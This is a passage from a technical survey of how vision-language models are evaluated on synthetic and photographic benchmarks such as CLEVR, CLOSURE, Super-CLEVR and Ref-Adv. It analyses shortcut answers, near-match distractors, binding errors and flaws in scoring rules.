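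Near matches make the effective question longer. In the earlier scene with ten objects, where gray cube 10 is at the far right, pruning can remove only the word "large" from the question "What shape is the small red metal thing left of the large blue cube?" This shortens the program from eleven functions to ten. If "blue" were removed too, the small red metal sphere would also match, because it is left of cube 10. CLEVR's random scenes contain near matches only by chance, so many of its questions shrink much more.

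### When "in front of" means the front half of the picture

Relations allow a similar shortcut. One CLEVR question is about the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. The picture has only one purple cube in its lower half. A model that treats "in front of" as "near the bottom of the picture" will find the cube without looking for the sphere.

Johnson and colleagues identified such questions by changing what *relate* does. The original function finds objects in front of a given object, while the altered one ignores that object and returns everything in the front half of the picture. The other directions work the same way. If the altered program still gives the original answer, the question doesn't require the model to compare two positions.

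The attention model did significantly worse on attribute questions once Johnson and colleagues excluded these cases. On the remaining counting questions, no image model beat the network that saw no pictures. On the remaining existence questions, none did better than always giving the most frequent answer. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to rely on absolute position rather than the meaning of the relations. A model using this shortcut still uses the picture and responds to the word "front", so neither a blind baseline nor a check that the model reads the question would reveal the shortcut.

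### What naming the majority earns

A scene-majority default, such as always naming the most common shape in the picture, uses even less of the question. Its expected score is easy to calculate if shapes are random and independent of the description.

Let n be the number of objects and M the number that have the most common shape. The description picks out its target without regard to shape, so the target is equally likely to be any of the n objects. The guess is then right with probability M/n. Averaging over all possible scenes gives

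expected accuracy = E[M] / n

With three objects and three shapes, there are 27 equally likely arrangements. All three objects match in 3 of them (M = 3), exactly two match in 18 (M = 2), and all differ in 6 (M = 1). The average of M is (9 + 36 + 6) / 27, or about 1.89, and dividing by three gives 63%. The other figures below come from the same formula.

| Attribute | Possible values | Blind guess | Majority, 3 objects | Majority, 10 objects |
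|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size or material | 2 | 50% | 75% | 62% |
| Shape | 3 | 33% | 63% | 49% |
| Colour | 8 | 12.5% | 45% | 30% |

Guessing the most common shape in the scene would be right about 54% of the time, averaged over scenes of three to ten objects, if all eight scene sizes are equally common. A model that properly checked half its shape questions and guessed the most common shape on the rest would score about 77%.

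Balancing the answers doesn't remove this advantage. It makes "cube" the right answer about a third of the time over the whole dataset, but cubes are still more likely to be the answer in pictures where most objects are cubes. The default answer is right even in the brown-cube scene, because two of its three objects are brown. The effective question there still includes the word "cube", since pruning stops as soon as the remaining objects would lead to different answers. A model can therefore get the right answer with less work than the effective question suggests.

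These figures are calculations of how accurate the rule would be, not evidence that any model uses it. The assumption of independence also fails for some questions. A phrase such as "left of the cube" requires the scene to have exactly one cube, so the target must be a sphere or a cylinder. In a scene of ten objects, the majority rule would then be right 64% of the time, while guessing between those two shapes without seeing the image would be right half the time. The blind network scored only about 33% on shape questions overall, so it gained little from such clues. Running the rule on CLEVR's released scene files, which list every object, would give its exact accuracy.

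### New combinations of attributes

Johnson and colleagues also used CLEVR to create a frequency default and test for it, in what they called the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT). They trained models on scenes where every cube was gray, blue, brown or yellow, every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan, and spheres came in all eight colours. They then tested the models on scenes where cubes and cylinders had swapped colours.

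When asked for the colour of a cube or cylinder, the attention model scored 85% with the training colours and 51% after the swap. Its accuracy on spheres hardly changed, so it could still recognise the colours. The shape seems to have biased its answers towards the colours that shape had in training. The bias didn't always determine the answer, because a model that gave only each shape's training colours would have scored zero. Accuracy on questions about material fell less, from 90% to 81%. Both shapes had come in both materials during training, so shape did not predict material.

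Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, point out that CoGenT changed the pictures but not the questions. Training questions could still mention red cubes, although no training picture contained one. If a question asked whether there was a red cube, the answer during training would always have been "no", which could itself teach a default.

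Berlot-Attwell and colleagues built CLEVR-HOPE, a dataset that leaves a pair of properties, such as "rubber cylinder", out of both pictures and questions. It has 29 versions, each with a different missing pair, and 560,000 training examples. They trained LXMERT, an early transformer model for pictures and text, and measured the difference between its accuracy on pairs it had seen and on the missing pair, which they call the systematicity gap.

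More training data raised accuracy overall, but the average gap levelled off at 5 to 6 percentage points. The number of possible combinations mattered more. For missing pairs of material and shape, which have six possible combinations (two materials and three shapes), the gap settled at 7 to 14 points. For pairs with 16 or more combinations, such as material and colour, it was usually close to zero.

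In both cases, the model could have learned a default that was always right in training. If "rubber cylinder" is missing, every cylinder in training is metal, and if "cyan rubber" is missing, every cyan object is metal. The model seems to have relied on such defaults much more with shape and material, which have only six combinations. With material and colour, seven of the eight colours still came in both materials, which may have taught the model that the two attributes vary independently.

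The comparison changes both the number of combinations and the kind of attribute. To separate their effects, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used only colour and shape and varied the number of combinations in training from 4 to 24. Fewer combinations again led to a larger gap. The models are old, though, and LXMERT's object detector may already have been able to recognise the shapes.

The same study also included a simpler test, with one object per picture and questions such as "Are any rubber cylinders visible?" Always answering "no" would score 75%, so a score of 80% would be only five points better. With enough training data, over 93% of the combinations of model and missing pair scored above 75%.

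### New combinations of words

Models soon scored between 97% and 99% on CLEVR. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such models could handle familiar phrases in unfamiliar contexts by keeping the pictures the same and changing the questions.

CLEVR's questions contain spatial phrases, such as "left of the red cylinder", and matching phrases, such as "the same size as the red block". Matching phrases appear only in certain positions and, for example, are never joined to a spatial phrase with "and". CLOSURE includes such combinations, as in a question about the colour of an object that is both left of the red cylinder and the same size as the red block. It has seven tests of new combinations, each with 3,600 test questions.

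The table shows three of the models. FiLM and MAC are networks that answer directly from the picture and question, without writing a program. NS-VQA turns the picture into a list of objects and the question into a program, then runs the program on the list.

| New combination | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: matching phrase containing a spatial one | 93.4% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Existence: spatial phrase containing a matching one | 62.0% | 76.8% | 97.3% |
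| Comparison with a matching phrase | 66.2% | 65.3% | 96.1% |
| Comparison with a matching and a spatial phrase | 65.8% | 66.2% | 95.4% |
| Counting with "or" and a matching phrase | 34.4% | 75.2% | 69.5% |
| Counting with "or", a matching and a spatial phrase | 35.2% | 70.4% | 50.4% |
| Attribute with "and", a matching and a spatial phrase | 41.4% | 63.7% | 33.3% |

Existence and comparison questions have yes/no answers, so FiLM's 62% is only 12 points better than random guessing. Many results also varied widely between training runs. NS-VQA's 69.5%, for example, has a standard deviation of 28 points.

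A drop in accuracy on new combinations doesn't prove that a model is giving default answers. NS-VQA learns only to translate questions into programs, and it applies every filter in a program exactly. Its errors come from translating the question incorrectly and then checking the wrong constraints.

Bahdanau and colleagues also tested a neural module network, which trains a small network for each function and connects these networks in the order the program requires. Even with the correct programs, it scored only 44.8% and 47.9% on the two kinds of counting question. The small networks had learned to work in the arrangements used in training and often failed in others. A redesigned version that passed less information between them scored 91.5% and 88.6%.

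A little extra training recovered much of the lost accuracy. Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 examples of each new kind of question, repeated many times, to the original training data. MAC's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 93.0% on the "and" questions and from 65.3% to 80.7% on comparisons with one matching phrase. These gains don't show whether MAC already had most of the necessary skills or learned the new question patterns from the added examples.

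### Rare values and spare words

*Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simple shapes with 21 models of cars, buses, aeroplanes, motorbikes and bicycles. This let the researchers vary four things separately: how complex the objects look, how many unnecessary words the questions contain, how common each value is, and which colours go with which shapes.

They made each shape, colour and material in the training scenes half as common as the one before it. With eight colours, the most common appears on about half the objects and the rarest on about 0.4%. The table compares mDETR, a transformer that had learned to find objects from text descriptions, with NSVQA, the program-based method that Bahdanau and colleagues tested.

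| Test scenes | mDETR, balanced training | mDETR, uneven training | NSVQA, uneven training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same uneven frequencies | 79.06% | 90.66% | 92.53% |
| Common values | 80.75% | 87.46% | 92.48% |
| Rare values | 81.50% | 60.94% | 75.32% |
| Frequencies reversed | 79.13% | 56.98% | 71.32% |

Training on scenes where some values were more common than others raised mDETR's score by more than 11 points on scenes with the same frequencies, but lowered it by more than 20 on rare values. Testing only on scenes like those in training would therefore make the model appear to have improved. As in VQA-VS, the model also sees fewer examples of rare values, so the fall reflects both a preference for common answers and poorer recognition of rare ones. NSVQA applies its filters exactly, yet its score still fell by 17 points between common and rare values, which suggests that recognition matters.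 mDETR's score fell by more than 26 points. Default answers could explain the difference, but the two models also recognise objects in different ways.

The results on unnecessary words are more relevant to whether models check a question's constraints. Li and colleagues wrote one version of the questions with every valid attribute and relation in the description, and another with only the necessary ones. After training on the long descriptions, mDETR scored 90.42% on questions with long descriptions but 66.28% on questions with short ones. NSVQA scored 92.80% and 92.67%. Extra words give a model several ways to find the object and may also give it clues to the answer. Li and colleagues suggest that models like NSVQA are less likely to learn accidental links between question and answer because these models carry out each step independently.

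Uneven pairings of colour and shape reduced accuracy less than uneven frequencies did. When mDETR trained on scenes where each vehicle had its own typical colours, its accuracy fell from 82.45% on similar scenes to 77.03% on scenes with random pairings. Accuracy fell much more in CoGenT, but that test ruled out half the colours for each of two shapes and used a weaker model.

### How recent models score

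CLEVR's own questions are now easy even for small models. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, Amjith (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has three billion parameters, on 500 of CLEVR's validation questions. The model scored 97.4% before any further training, and 98.4% or 98.6% after reinforcement learning on CLEVR questions.

A score of 97.4% leaves little room for defaults that are often wrong. If a model guessed by naming the majority and was right 54% of the time, it could do this on at most about 6% of the questions and still reach that score. It could ignore unnecessary constraints much more often, because ignoring them doesn't change the answer when the effective question is short.

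The score may also reflect training on CLEVR's questions, which have been public for years, or on very similar ones. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, note that tests such as CLEVR were designed to expose shortcuts, not to keep test questions out of training data collected from the web.

Results on new questions about CLEVR scenes are less uniform. For *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote their own question templates and worked out the answers from CLEVR's lists of objects. They generated 150 questions of each of four types and tested seven models on them.

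| Model | Attribute | Counting | Existence | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.0% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51.2% | 64.0% | 79.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4% | 64.0% | 94.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.3% | 30.0% | 97.7% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.1% | 87.3% | 96.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.1% | 89.3% | 99.2% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% | 33.9% |

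These scores leave out questions with faulty labels. Wang and colleagues checked all 600 questions against the scenes and found problems with 138. Of these, 94 were relation questions, or 63% of all relation questions. In 70 of the 94, the description fitted more than one object, and the other 24 had more than one correct answer. The audit found no problems with the counting questions.

If a question has two correct answers but the key lists only one, a model can check every constraint and still be marked wrong. In an unaudited set of relation questions, a researcher could easily mistake these correct answers for defaults. The faults were in the new questions, not in CLEVR's own, whose generator rejects descriptions that fit several objects.

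Low scores remained after the audit, but only 56 relation questions were left, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 11 to 13 points. Wang and colleagues also marked only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which penalises models that explain before they answer. This may be why Qwen3.8-27B scored 30.0% on counting while the smaller and older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 98.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would have scored only 12.7% under a simpler rule that searches for the exact text of the correct answer, because that rule doesn't match "three" with "3".

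Amjith used a rule of that simpler kind, which can miss correct answers but also accept wrong ones, for instance by finding "no" inside "not". CLEVR's own questions contain many relations, and a three-billion-parameter model answered nearly all of those questions correctly. A larger model from the same family failed more than half of the new relation questions about the same kind of scene. The scoring rule and possible familiarity with CLEVR's questions make these results hard to reconcile. Testing one model on both sets of questions with the same scoring rule would show how much of the difference comes from the questions themselves.

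### From cubes to photographs

All this evidence comes from templated scenes of simple objects, so it may not apply to photographs. Some results support this concern. The model that scored 97.4% on CLEVR scored 46.8% on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, and reinforcement learning on CLEVR raised this to at most 49.4%. However, A-OKVQA also requires outside knowledge, so a model could fail there even if it checked every constraint in the question.

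The ranking of models can also change from one dataset to another. On Super-CLEVR's standard test, NSVQA beat mDETR by 92.8% to 82.4%. On GQA, a set of structured questions about photographs, mDETR scored 61.67% and NSVQA 39.58%. Applying every filter exactly helps little when the list of objects is wrong. Johnson and colleagues had warned that a system built by hand for CLEVR's small world could do well there and fail elsewhere, and they recommended using CLEVR alongside other datasets.

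Some weaknesses carry over from synthetic scenes to photographs. Li and colleagues gradually removed unnecessary words from the GQA questions, as they had done with their synthetic ones. By the end, mDETR had lost 14.56 points and NSVQA 7.02, while NSCL, another model that works through a program step by step, had lost only 2.59. NSCL started 5.5 points behind mDETR and finished 6.4 points ahead. The models that relied most on unnecessary words in the synthetic scenes also did so with photographs, although this is a single comparison of one kind of weakness.

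The objection therefore applies more to high scores than to specific failures. A high CLEVR score doesn't show that a model will find the right objects in a crowded photograph. But when a model still answers with a cube's old colours after the palettes change, clutter and unfamiliar objects can't be the reason, because the scenes contain neither. The same habit may be harder to notice with photographs, where the usual answer is more often right.

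## Controlled scenes: several constraints at once

In CLEVR's random scenes, a model can often skip a constraint and still answer correctly. Researchers can prevent this by building scenes in which every object except the target is a near match. Psychologists have long used such scenes to study human vision, and several groups have tested vision-language models on them.

### Searching for a green T

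Suppose a picture is full of letters and the question is whether one of them is a green T. If all the other letters are red Ts, the model can answer by checking for green, because only the target would be green. Psychologists call this disjunctive search. If the other letters are a mixture of green Ls and red Ts, the search is conjunctive. Each of these letters is a near match because it meets one of the two constraints. The picture contains both green and Ts whether or not it contains a green T, so a list of its features doesn't answer the question. The model has to know which colour belongs to which letter.

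Exact counts of single features would still reveal the answer. Suppose we add the number of green letters to the number of Ts. Each green L or red T adds one to this sum and a green T adds two, so the sum is one higher than the number of letters if the picture contains a green T. With dozens of letters, this would take very precise counting.

The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that people solve such problems by attending to one location at a time and joining the features they find there. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* points out that vision-language models process all the patches of a picture in parallel, without an explicit step for selecting a location. People also make binding errors when they have to respond quickly. They are accurate when they have enough time, but searching for a combination of features takes longer as the number of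 objects grows.

*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* tested four older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Ultra 1.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4v) on disjunctive and conjunctive search. The pictures had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half of them also contained the target. In the disjunctive task with flat shapes, the models looked for a green circle among red circles. In the conjunctive task, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. In conjunctive search, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and did much worse as the number rose. Crowding alone doesn't explain these errors, because all four models were always right in disjunctive search, however many distractors there were.

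The two tasks also differed in the number of constraints. The disjunctive prompt asked only whether there were any green shapes, so a model that tends to drop constraints had nothing to drop. The kind of mistake a model makes in conjunctive search can help to identify the cause:

| What the model does | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Checks both constraints | "true" | "false" |
| Checks only colour or only shape | "true" | "true" (wrong) |
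| Joins the colour and shape of different objects | "true" | "true" (wrong) |
| Misses the target | "false" (wrong) | "false" |
| Gives "false" as a default | "false" (wrong) | "false" |

The published results combine both kinds of picture, so they don't show which mistake was more common. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, scored the two kinds separately in scenes of 20 to 50 objects. They did so because simpler models often default to "false", which makes them look accurate when the target is absent. With V for accuracy on pictures that contain the target and I for accuracy on those that don't, their score is the harmonic mean:

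2 × V × I / (V + I)

A model that always answers "false" is right half the time, but the harmonic mean of its accuracy on pictures with a target and its accuracy on pictures without one is zero. Llama 4 scored 0.00 on this measure for flat scenes of every size, so it must have been wrong about every picture in one of the two halves. GPT-4o scored 0.25 on flat scenes with 40 objects. If it was right about every picture without a target, it found the target in only about 14% of the pictures that had one.

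A model can wrongly answer "false" by default or because it searched and missed the target. The prompt asked models to describe every letter before answering, so their descriptions could help distinguish these cases, but the score uses only the final answer. Neither study can detect a scene-majority default in this task, because "true" and "false" don't name anything in the picture.

### Drawing lines on the picture

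Izadi and colleagues also tried to make models search one region at a time. They drew three horizontal lines across each picture, numbered the four strips and told the model to scan them in order. On flat scenes, this raised GPT-4o's average search score from 0.48 to 0.73 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.34 to 0.66. Llama 4 reached only 0.02.

On every task, telling GPT-4o to think step by step helped less than the lines did. In another experiment, GPT-4o described a scene in four strips, and it did better when the strips were drawn on the picture than when it was told to imagine them. This fits the idea that the model had trouble keeping the objects apart.

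The lines also improved counting. On flat scenes with 10 to 20 objects, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 12.0% to 38.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 5.8% to 40.8%. Most of GPT-4o's improvement depended on numbering the lines. In a separate comparison, its counting accuracy was 16.9% without lines, 19.1% with unnumbered lines and 31.6% with numbered ones. In search, unnumbered lines worked almost as well as numbered ones. The benefits were smaller on photographs, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B's counting accuracy fell from 18.9% to 17.3%.

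### Describing crowded scenes

Asking a model to list every object gives a more detailed record of its mistakes than a yes/no question. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, the same four models listed the shape and colour of each object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. The researchers varied the number of feature triplets, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which could lead a model to wrongly report a yellow X. Errors rose with both the number of triplets and the number of objects.

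The researchers varied the number of colours and shapes to get scenes with different numbers of triplets. Colours are easier to guess in a scene with few of them, because each is more common. If models were filling gaps with common values, they should have made fewer errors in scenes with many shared features. Errors increased instead, which is better evidence of interference between objects than of scene-majority defaults.

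A simpler counting task in the same study also suggests interference. The models counted up to about five objects very accurately but were much less accurate with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. Identical objects are easy to recognise but hard to tell apart, so a model may lose track of which ones it has counted.

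The researchers scored scene descriptions by edit distance, which measures how much a description must change to match the scene. Izadi and colleagues define their own version, in which they first remove every object the model described correctly. For each remaining object, they add one point if the model got only the shape or only the colour right, and two if it missed the object entirely.

Suppose a scene contains a red circle and a green square. A model that swaps the colours makes two partial errors and gets two points. A model that reports the red circle and misses the square also gets two points. The total therefore doesn't distinguish binding errors from missed objects. It also doesn't distinguish near matches from scene-majority defaults, since a model loses one point whether it gives a neighbouring object's colour or the most common colour in the scene.

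Crowding also affected this measure differently across models. GPT-4o's average distance on flat scenes rose from 0.70 with 10 objects to 3.32 with 20, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 4.68 to 1.45. On flat scenes, drawing lines reduced the average distance for three of the four models but increased it for Llama 4.

### Seeing the shapes but miscounting them

Drawing lines on a picture and adding an instruction to follow them changes both the picture and the prompt. Chen and colleagues raised this objection and built ReGap-Bench, which changes only the picture. They generated 200 scenes for each of five tasks and drew each scene with and without visual aids such as numbers, shading or grid lines.

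In the counting task, a model sees 5 to 47 outlined shapes arranged in rows and columns and counts those of one class, such as parallelograms. A scene has 19 shapes on average, of which 3.2 belong to the class being counted. Tick marks and right-angle symbols make the classes unambiguous, and the prompt includes rules such as that squares count as rectangles.

Chen and colleagues first checked whether Claude Opus 4.7 could see the shapes:

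| Question to Claude Opus 4.7 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| How many shapes are there in total? | 96.5% |
| Does this single cropped shape belong to the class? | 95.9% |
| How many shapes of that class are there? | 72.0% |

The first result largely rules out missed shapes as the cause. In scenes with up to 30 shapes, the model gave the right total 174 times out of 175. It also seems able to keep a long count when it doesn't have to sort the shapes, although it may have calculated some totals from the rows and columns.

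Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the counting errors don't come from missing or misreading individual shapes. The second result supports this less strongly than it seems to, because small error rates add up across many shapes. If the model judged each of 19 shapes correctly with probability 0.959, and the errors were independent, it would get all of them right only about 45% of the time, well below the 72.0% it achieved.

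However, the 95.9% comes mainly from shapes that belong to the class, because the researchers cropped one of those whenever the scene had any. For the average of 3.2 such shapes, the same calculation gives 87%. An error rate of about 1.2% on the remaining shapes would then bring accuracy down to 72%. The check didn't measure that rate in scenes containing the target class, so misreading remains a possible explanation.

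Numbering the shapes without revealing their class is a better test. It raised counting accuracy by about 6 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by about 17 points for GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3-VL-30B, so not all the errors come from shapes the models cannot recognise. But Claude regained only about a fifth of the 28 points it was missing, which leaves most of its errors unexplained. Numbering may also lead models to process the shapes one at a time, which could improve recognition as well.

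The models' written responses suggest why some gained more than others. Without printed numbers, Gemini assigned its own in 52.0% of its responses and scanned by row or column in another 31.5%. GPT-5.4 mini used one of these methods in only 15.5% of its responses. In the rest, it used vague phrases such as "the upper-left one" or gave no clear method, and in one example it counted the same ellipse twice. When numbers were printed, GPT-5.4 mini referred to them in 86.0% of its responses.

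Numbering improved counting accuracy by 11.3 points on average. Other marks added to the same scenes had much less effect. Shading raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and grid lines lowered it by 4.1. Larger models counted better overall, but numbering still added 9.0 to 23.5 points for each of six Qwen3-VL models ranging from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters.

Visual aids also helped with the other tasks, though sometimes for a different reason:

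| Task | Visual aid | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Count shapes of one class | number beside each shape | 6.0–17.5 |
| Put clocks in order of time | numbers on the dials | 8.5–25.0 |
| Put shapes in order of size | shading | 4.0–11.0 |
| Put shapes in order of size | grid lines | 2.0–8.0 |
| Predict the result of several moves and turns | grid lines | 2.0–5.5 |

The numbers on the clocks made individual clocks easier to read. Claude's share of correct readings, for example, rose from 10.6% to 28.6%. Gains on that task are therefore partly due to better perception. In the fifth task, ranking angles by size, shading brought only small gains.

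ReGap-Bench marks counts as wrong without recording which mistake led to them. For example, a model asked to count rectangles might leave out the squares, count every four-sided shape or give a typical small number. The counting questions also have only one constraint, the class of the shape, so they test whether a model can apply one condition to many objects but not whether it can combine several conditions.

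### Objects shared by two pictures

A question about two pictures can also impose two constraints at once. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) showed models two scenes and a list of objects and asked which objects appeared in both. An object in only one scene is a near match. The benchmark, Common-O, has about 10,500 such pairs of scenes, some photographed and some computer-generated, with three to seven objects in each scene.

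GPT-4o did best of the models tested, with 35% of its answers entirely correct. On a harder set with 8 to 16 objects per picture, no model got above about 1%. The models did much better when Ross and colleagues asked about a single object in a single picture, and they attribute the difference to the need to reason across scenes.

The scoring rule explains some of that difference. The single-picture test requires one correct judgement, while the main test requires the whole list to be right. With six objects and two pictures, a model that is right 90% of the time about each object in each picture would make all twelve judgements correctly only 28% of the time. Some mistakes wouldn't change the final answer, but the two scores still aren't directly comparable. A fairer control would be to ask the model about each object in each picture separately and then combine the answers.

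Ross and colleagues also measured how often models chose an object that wasn't in both pictures, which they call hallucination. On the main set, models did this for at least one object in 53% of cases. The measure doesn't isolate near matches, because it counts objects that appear in one picture together with objects that appear in neither, and only the first kind of error could result from checking just one of the two constraints. It also has no category for scene-majority defaults.

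Accuracy tended to fall when the shared objects were similar to one another. Ross and colleagues suggest that models may rely on which objects usually appear together, which would be a knowledge default. But similar objects are also easier to confuse, so binding errors or misperception could also explain the result.

### Locating a described object in a photograph

To test several constraints at once in photographs, researchers ask a model to locate a described object, such as "the blue bike behind the red car". The model draws a box around the object or chooses a box from a list. Its answer usually counts as correct if its overlap with the right box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover.

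The noun in the description can make this much easier. If the photograph has only one bike, a model can ignore the colour and the position. Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, tested how much of the description two systems of the time needed. They used a dataset now usually called RefCOCOg and retrained the systems on altered descriptions. The results for one of them, CMN, were:

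| Description given to CMN | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Full description | 70.5% |
| Only nouns and adjectives | 68.7% |
| All words in random order | 67.5% |
| Only nouns | 64.2% |
| Only adjectives | 58.5% |
| No description | 41.1% |
| Random choice of box | 20.4% |

Without any description, CMN still did twice as well as random guessing. The dataset's builders had described only objects that shared the picture with others of the same type. Some types rarely appeared in such groups, so a system could rule them out without reading the description.

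Cirik and colleagues also built a simple system that used the description only to predict the object's category. The right object was among its top two choices 84.2% of the time but ranked first only 48.8% of the time. The category thus narrowed the search to a few objects, and CMN gained another 22 points from the rest of the description or from better use of the image. Because the researchers retrained CMN for each row, the table shows how much accuracy each kind of information allows, not which words a system trained on full descriptions would ignore.

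Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, measured how often people need word order to find the object a description refers to. They shuffled the words in RefCOCOg descriptions and showed each one to five people. For 83.7% of the test items, at least three of the five still found the right object. Akula and colleagues called these items easy and the rest hard. They then had people rewrite the hard descriptions so that mostly the same words referred to a different object in the picture. For example, "the blue bike behind the red car" became "the red car behind the blue bike".

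| Model | Easy | Hard | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 67.11% | 54.47% | 42.90% |
| CMN | 69.55% | 68.63% | 49.50% |
| MattNet | 80.96% | 65.94% | 54.64% |
| ViLBERT | 85.93% | 72.00% | 70.90% |
| People (100 items each) | 98% | 95% | 96% |

CMN did almost as well on the hard items as on the easy ones but lost 19 points on the rewritten ones, so it had probably answered many hard items correctly without using word order. ViLBERT, the newest of these models, lost only about one point between the hard and rewritten items. Akula and colleagues report accuracy but not which wrong box each model chose. In the example above, a model that ignores word order would choose the bike, which the description mentions as a reference object. That mistake is neither a near match nor a scene-majority default.

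### Recent tests with near matches

Vision-language models now score above 90% on some of the older tests. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with near matches in every photograph. It has the same name as Akula and colleagues' rewritten set but contains different items. Dong and colleagues selected photographs with at least three objects of the target's category. They used GPT-4o to find the object most similar to the target, list the differences, and write descriptions with just enough detail to identify the target. Human annotators wrote some of the other descriptions. Three annotators had to agree that each description was correct and that the picture contained a near match. Only 18.7% of the machine-written descriptions passed.

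To check that the test needs the full description, Dong and colleagues altered the descriptions in several ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

| Description | RefCOCO | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 92.7% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| One detail removed | 88.0% | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| Words in random order | 82.8% | 75.3% | 41.5% |
| Only "the one" | 35.1% | 38.3% | 21.4% |

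Dong and colleagues take the larger losses on Ref-Adv as evidence that it allows fewer shortcuts. But removing a detail from the description lowers accuracy surprisingly little. If every detail were necessary, at least two objects would fit the shortened description. If a model had used the full description and now guessed between two objects, its accuracy would fall by half, to about 29%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy was still 51.9%.

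Some of the details may have been unnecessary, or the target may have been the more prominent object. The model may also have often failed to use the detail even when it was there, so removing it would change nothing. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to locate the objects from the shortened descriptions. If people could no longer tell which object was meant but the model's choice stayed the same, the model probably hadn't used the missing detail.

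Newer models do better on Ref-Adv but still make many mistakes. On a public subset of 1,142 items, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 68.0%, and a much smaller one with 27 billion parameters scored 67.3%. Reasoning before answering made a bigger difference than model size. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 47.2% when it answered directly, while the version trained to reason scored 59.5%. The largest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy fell to 56.6% on pictures with seven or more other objects of the same category as the target.

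Dong and colleagues write that models often choose the near match, but they don't report how often. Some errors may also come from drawing the box badly. When the overlap had to reach 90%, the largest Qwen3.5 model's score fell from 68.0% to 34.2%.

These results don't support the broad claim that current models go by the category and ignore the modifiers. A model that picked at random among objects of the right category would score far below 68% on Ref-Adv, since a picture has about four other objects of that category on average. *From What to Which* (2026) also found that a full description locates an object better than its noun alone. In *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (2025), researchers added details to questions without changing the correct answers, and the scores of three models fell in most cases, which couldn't happen if the models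 ignored the added words.

Models may still ignore particular kinds of words. According to *Mastering Negation* (2026), systems that locate objects can overlook negation, so when asked for "the cat not in black", they may pick the black cat. About a fifth of the descriptions in Dong and colleagues' test contain a negation, but the overall scores don't show how many of the errors come from overlooking it.

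### Near match or majority?

No published study appears to directly separate scene-majority defaults from near matches. The closest evidence on majorities is the grid test by Vo and colleagues, in which models that miscounted an altered cell often gave the number the surrounding cells suggested. The question gave that cell's position, so the test had no near matches, meaning objects that meet all but one of several constraints.

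*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a more literal example of a majority affecting an answer. A picture contained an insect and a flower together with a dog bed, a food bowl, a tennis ball and a bone-shaped toy. The correct answer was "insect", but Qwen3-VL-Thinking noted that most of the items were related to dogs and answered "dog". However, the task was to name the main subject, so there was no list of constraints to check. Distractors also sometimes took up more of the picture than the target, so the effect of their number is hard to separate from the effect of their size.

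*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. This suggests that near matches interfere, but the attention measurements don't show which object determined the answer.

A direct test needs scenes in which the near matches and the majority would lead to different wrong answers. In the earlier scene with ten objects, for example, the near matches are spheres and the majority are cubes. Researchers could count the two kinds of wrong answer over many such scenes, rotating the shapes as before.

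The scene-description experiments could provide some evidence without new pictures. The researchers know every object in their generated scenes, and the models listed a shape and colour for each one. The researchers could therefore check whether each wrong colour was the most common in the scene or the colour of another object of the same shape. Only cases where these two colours differ would be informative, and the most useful would come from scenes with a clear majority colour.

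## Pictures altered so that the usual answer is wrong

A model's default answer is hard to predict for a scene of coloured blocks, but easier to predict for familiar things. If a model doesn't check a picture of a dog, it will probably answer that the dog has four legs. Researchers can therefore add a fifth leg to the picture and see whether the model still answers "four". Such a picture is a prior-conflict image, because it conflicts with what the model learned before seeing it.

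### Sorting the errors

On a picture of a five-legged dog, "five" is right, "four" is the usual answer, and "three" or "six" is some other error. The usual answer points to a knowledge default. Other wrong counts point to trouble with seeing or counting, since nothing a model knows about dogs would suggest them. The measure is the share of errors that match the usual answer:

usual answers / (usual answers + other wrong answers)

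In CounterCount, the set of paired pictures by Alzahrani and colleagues, models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong count for 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of the wrong answers, as mentioned earlier. Each question had four options, so a model picking a wrong option at random would choose the usual count about a third of the time. When the models had to supply a number themselves, the usual count still made up 74% of the wrong answers.

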